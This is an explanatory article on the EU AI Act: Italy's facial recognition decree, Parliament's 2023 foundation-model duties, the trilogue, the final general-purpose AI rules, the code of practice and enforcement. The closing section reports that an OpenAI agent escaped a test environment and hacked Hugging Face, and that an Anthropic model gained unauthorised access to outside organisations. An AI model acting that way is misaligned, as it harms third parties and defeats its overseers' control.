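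*Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium* (Rijtano, 2026) revealed that the stadium had a facial recognition system from 2021 to 2025 without an adequate legal basis. When the system was on, cameras took seven photographs of each person entering and stored them for seven days with the person's name and seat number. After a crime, an operator could search all the spectators' faces for a match. In May 2025, the data protection authority demanded that the Interior Ministry suspend the system, and the ministry did so the next day.

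The Italian government then drafted a decree to regulate police use of facial recognition. For live identification, it largely repeats the AI Act's exceptions. Each authorisation lasts up to 15 days, can be extended by another 15, and must define the area and the people sought, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. If the police lack authorisation, they must delete the data unless it was "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The decree does not list the cases this exception covers, and the data protection authority had warned that such an exception would weaken the safeguards.

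*Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, explains that a public prosecutor gives permission when the police want to use live facial recognition to prevent a crime, while a judge gives permission in criminal investigations. In Italy, prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so the government can argue that they are the "judicial authority" that Article 5 requires. But in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to phone records. The Court might apply the same reasoning to facial recognition.

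The rules for recordings caused more controversy. The first draft let the police convert the faces of everyone at a stadium, concert or demonstration into biometric data and keep the data for seven days in case a crime occurred. In July 2026 a Commission spokesperson said there was "a clear prohibition" on using AI to monitor people's daily movements in public spaces (Magenta, 2026, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*). Benifei said the decree risked "allowing the mass collection of biometric data" and announced an urgent question to the Commission.

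The government changed the draft before approving it on 4 August. According to press reports that Rijtano cites, the police could still photograph everyone and keep the images for seven days, but could create biometric data only after a crime. This answers part of the objection, since the police would no longer hold a searchable database of people who had done nothing wrong, although they would still have the photographs needed to create one.

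The decree was not yet in force on 9 September. On 1 October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy was deploying the technology, and that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was monitoring privacy and surveillance concerns as use of the technology spread in Europe.

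## Rules for foundation models and generative AI, and when they would apply

Parliament's rules for foundation models were new, whereas the dispute over facial recognition concerned exceptions to a ban the Commission had already proposed. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position placed duties directly on the companies that develop foundation models. Much of the discussion at the press conference was about timing, because people were already using ChatGPT and the law was still years from taking effect.

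### Duties for every foundation model

Article 28b set out what a developer had to do before releasing a foundation model such as GPT-4. These requirements applied whether the developer sold the model separately, built it into a product, offered it online or gave it away under an open-source licence. Parliament's exemption for open-source components therefore did not cover foundation models.

The broadest duty required developers to show that they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to document any that remained. Such risks are harder to foresee for a language model than for a hiring tool, because the developer of a language model cannot list everything that people will build with it.

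Developers could use only datasets they had checked for suitable sources and possible bias. They also had to test the model, with the help of independent experts, for qualities including safety, cybersecurity, interpretability (how well people can understand how it works) and corrigibility (how easily they can correct it). Article 28b required "appropriate levels" of each but set no thresholds. In 2023 nobody could explain in detail how a large language model produced a particular answer, so the interpretability requirement would have depended heavily on what regulators accepted as appropriate.

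Other duties were more administrative. The developer had to:

- write technical documentation and instructions for companies building on the model, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years
- set up a quality management system
- make it possible to measure the model's energy use, and reduce that use once standards existed
- register the model in an EU database.

The documentation mattered because a company that builds hiring software on someone else's model cannot meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems without knowing how the model works.

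### Extra duties for generative AI

Article 28b added three duties for models that generate text, images, audio or video. According to the European Parliament's summary, the first was to disclose that AI had generated the content, but Article 28b itself referred only to Article 52(1), which required chatbots to tell people that they were dealing with a machine. A separate paragraph made whoever used the system responsible for labelling deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people.

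Developers also had to train and design the model with adequate safeguards against generating illegal content, while respecting freedom of expression. The safeguards had to meet the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a single illegal answer would not automatically have broken the rule.

Finally, they had to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data. The creative industries had pressed for copyright protection during Parliament's negotiations, according to Agence Europe. Benifei told L'Hostis that authors could use the summary to seek compensation if they thought a developer had infringed their rights.

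### The "sharp teeth"

The Guardian reported fines of up to 7% of revenue, which Tudorache called "sharp teeth". Under Article 71 of the European Parliament's text, that maximum applied only to banned practices. For a breach of Article 28b, the maximum was €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher. A developer with revenue of €5 billion could have faced a fine of up to €100 million, rather than €350 million, for failing to assess its model's risks.

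Parliament halved the maximum fine for most breaches, which the Commission had proposed setting at €20 million or 4%. It kept the Commission's level only for failures to meet the data and transparency requirements for high-risk systems, and it raised the maximum for banned practices.

### Why the Council had no equivalent

National governments settled their text on 18 November 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later, and the Council formally adopted the text on 6 December without rules for generative AI. Benifei told L'Hostis that the rules were missing because governments had finished their work before the issue became so important.

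Timing is only part of the explanation, because the Council had considered general-purpose AI and chosen to postpone the details. It treated such AI mainly as a possible component of a high-risk system. If a company built a CV-screening tool on a general-purpose system, some of the high-risk requirements would also apply to that system. The Commission would decide how to apply them after a consultation and an impact assessment, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Council of EU* (2022). Parliament instead wanted requirements for the model itself, whatever people used it for.

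### The timetable and the 2024 elections

Tudorache told journalists that the "odds are very good we will finish negotiations by the end of the year", IAPP reported. He added that companies would need time to comply and governments time to set up regulators. The Commission and Parliament wanted most of the Act to apply two years after it entered into force, and the Council wanted three. Even with a quick deal, most of the Act would therefore not apply in time for the European elections of June 2024.

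For those elections, the speakers relied on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and on voluntary commitments by AI companies. The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and to undergo independent audits. These rules already applied before the elections, but they mostly deal with the spread of content. A video platform might have to act against a fake recording of a candidate, but the DSA would not require the company whose model produced it to mark it as AI-generated. In March 2024 the Commission published election guidelines under the DSA that advised large platforms to label deepfakes.

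Benifei wanted to go further. "I think we should discuss early implementation for foundation models and generative AI," he said, calling this "a personal opinion". Holistic AI credits the idea to Tudorache, but its paraphrase is weaker evidence than Agence Europe's direct quotation, and Bloomberg also credited Benifei. A week later, according to Agence Europe, Benifei was planning to raise partial early application at the July negotiations. Tudorache may still have supported the idea, since Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2023), a law firm's analysis of the mandate, attributes to both co-rapporteurs a suggestion to shorten the waiting period by six months for systems such as these. That would not have helped with the elections either, because eighteen months from a deal in December 2023 would have run until mid-2025.

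### From the first trilogue to the final vote

In June 2023 Benifei did not expect much trouble from governments over generative AI, although he told L'Hostis that strong lobbying might change their attitude. But the rules for models became a major obstacle in the autumn. In early November the Spanish presidency of the Council circulated a draft with duties for foundation models and extra duties for the most powerful ones, which it called "high-impact". France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

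Their argument fitted the original design of the AI Act. France also feared that Europe would fall behind in AI, as it had with the internet and social media. Two European developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict duties for models. However, regulating only the uses of AI would have left much of the burden on companies that build products with models they did not train. Those companies may be unable to find a security flaw or bias in the model, let alone correct it.

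Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights* quotes Benifei as saying on 15 November, "We want an agreement, we feel the urgency". The elections were a practical deadline because a missed deal could have meant a long delay under a new Parliament. The negotiators agreed on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks, three weeks before the date by which Tudorache had forecast a deal.

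The deal kept binding rules but divided them into two levels. Transparency duties would apply to all general-purpose models, and the most capable would also have to meet safety requirements. Developers of the most capable models could rely on codes of practice to comply until harmonised standards were ready. This gave France, Germany and Italy part of what they wanted, since industry would help write the codes, but the legal duties would still apply to a company that declined to sign.

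France still had doubts after the deal, some of them about trade secrets. Even so, the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text in February 2024, as Briganti reported for the Italian news agency ANSA. Parliament gave its final approval on 13 March, adopting a text that replaced the amendments of June 2023 (European Parliament, 2024).

### What became of early application and the AI Pact

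In February 2024, Benifei was still asking for early application, now specifically of the rules against disinformation and deepfakes. The final Act applied the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, a year before the general date. This was a bigger change than the six months the co-rapporteurs had mentioned, but the duties still took effect almost fourteen months after the elections. The rules on deepfakes, which were the most closely connected to voting, kept the general date of August 2026.

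The AI Pact was the Commission's plan for companies to apply parts of the Act voluntarily before they had to. Benifei told L'Hostis that it could increase transparency and reduce disinformation in the meantime, and that companies had a reason to cooperate because the rules would become mandatory anyway. A week after the vote, he also warned that the pact and a separate voluntary code of conduct must not have "a problematic impact" on the lawmakers' work.

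More than 100 companies signed the pact's first pledges in September 2024, three months after the elections and too late for the use Benifei had in mind. They promised to prepare a strategy for complying with the Act, identify systems likely to be high-risk and promote AI literacy among staff. Labelling deepfakes was one of the optional pledges.

### Article 28b and the final law

The final Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". The table compares the main duties with those in Article 28b.

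| | Parliament's Article 28b, June 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | All foundation models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Training data | Checks for suitable sources and bias | Documentation of sources and of methods for detecting bias |
| Testing | All foundation models, with independent experts | Required evaluations for models with systemic risk |
| Registration | EU database for all foundation models | No registration; developers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
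| Illegal output | Safeguards in generative models | No general duty |
| Copyright | Summary of copyrighted training data, for generative models | Copyright policy and summary of all training content, for all models |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of revenue | €15 million or 3% of revenue |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office |

In the final Act, the safety duties Parliament proposed apply mainly to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks, test the models for weaknesses by simulating attacks, protect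 them against theft and other security threats, and report serious incidents.

Companies can estimate before training begins whether a model will reach the threshold. But the threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, so the Commission's power to add models below the threshold matters. For smaller models, the Act leaves most of the responsibility for safety with companies that use them in particular products.

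The final Act is stricter on copyright than Parliament's version. The summary must cover all the content used for training and follow a template from the AI Office, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. This avoids a practical problem with Parliament's version. Copyright arises without registration, so a developer that collects billions of web pages cannot easily separate protected material from the rest.

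Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Article 28b had no such exemption. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The code of practice

The Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all developers. The third covers safety and security for models with systemic risk.

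Under the third chapter, a developer must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and release the model only if the risk is below that level. The developer chooses the limit, but setting it in advance stops the developer from moving it when a launch is close. The developer must also normally bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when the model is similar to one that has already met the code's requirements. This restores some of Article 28b's requirement for independent experts.

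OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Benifei and McNamara, who jointly led Parliament's group monitoring the Act, called the code a "compromise that retains core protections" in a statement reported in MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025).

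### Enforcement and the marking of AI-generated content

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce developers' duties. Its AI Office instead held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which remain its first choice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to demand information, test models, order changes, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market.

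The new rules on AI-generated content began to apply on the same day. Chatbots must tell users that they are not human, and users of AI must label deepfakes. Companies that supply generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output so that software can detect it. The omnibus gave suppliers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. More than 180 organisations had signed a separate code of practice on marking and labelling by early August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These rules go further than Article 28b's reference to chatbots and are closer to what the audience at the 2023 press conference had read in Parliament's press release.

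Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. The requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

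*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Part of the difficulty is probably that the Act mainly regulates models that a company places on the EU market, whereas the OpenAI agent escaped during a test. A request for information does not establish a breach, and no fine against a model developer had become public by early December 2026.

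The AI Office may also lack the staff for such cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.
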